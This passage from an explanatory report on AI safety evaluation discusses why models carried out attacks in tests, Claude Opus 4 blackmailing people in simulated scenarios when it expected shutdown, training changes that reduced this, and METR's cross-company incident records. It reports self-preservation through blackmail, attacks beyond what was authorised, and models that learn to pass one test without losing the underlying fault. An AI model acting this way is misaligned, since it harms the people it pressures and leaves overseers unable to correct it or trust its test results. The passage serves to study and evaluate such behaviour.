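Examining the model's activations gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less confident than it claimed, or that its confidence didn't match its statements. The rerun conversations are better evidence. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

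Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Two models from the same company had done similar things for apparently different reasons, so a change that restrained one might not have restrained the other.

### Blackmail after a change in training

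Under the continuity argument, a model's good record is evidence that its successor will behave well, but developers can also ask whether a new model will share its predecessor's faults. Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people in simulated scenarios when it believed they were going to shut it down. This was rare and hard to provoke, but Anthropic found such extreme actions were more common than in earlier models.

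By April 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude models learned the behaviour from their pretraining text and that post-training did not suppress it enough. If so, a new model trained on similar text would have the same tendency unless Anthropic changed the post-training.

After Anthropic changed how it trained Claude, blackmail in its tests fell. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

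Opus 4's bad record is no longer a good guide to later models, but their better scores don't prove that the cause of its bad behavior is gone. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on that test but not on separate audits. A new model trained this way might seem to have lost its predecessor's fault when it has only learned how to behave in one kind of scenario. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs tests that don't resemble the training.

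If pretraining still produces the tendency and later training suppresses it, an earlier model's clean record also depends on that later training. The next model may not behave as well, even if its overall training process is similar, if the developer changes or drops the part that suppressed the tendency. Anthropic could argue more strongly that a new model will behave like earlier ones if it could identify which training produced the good behaviour and show that the new model had received it too.

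### Records from several companies

A developer's own record leaves out what happens at other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) compares incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded what its user had allowed and how deceptive it was. A company can use a shared record like this to find tests it wouldn't have thought of. Anthropic has based one of its new tests partly on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

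METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of a single model at release. Regular assessments would let outsiders check the clean-record premise repeatedly, on models already in use. But a company that introduced a new model soon after an assessment would still need a reason to think the results applied to that model.
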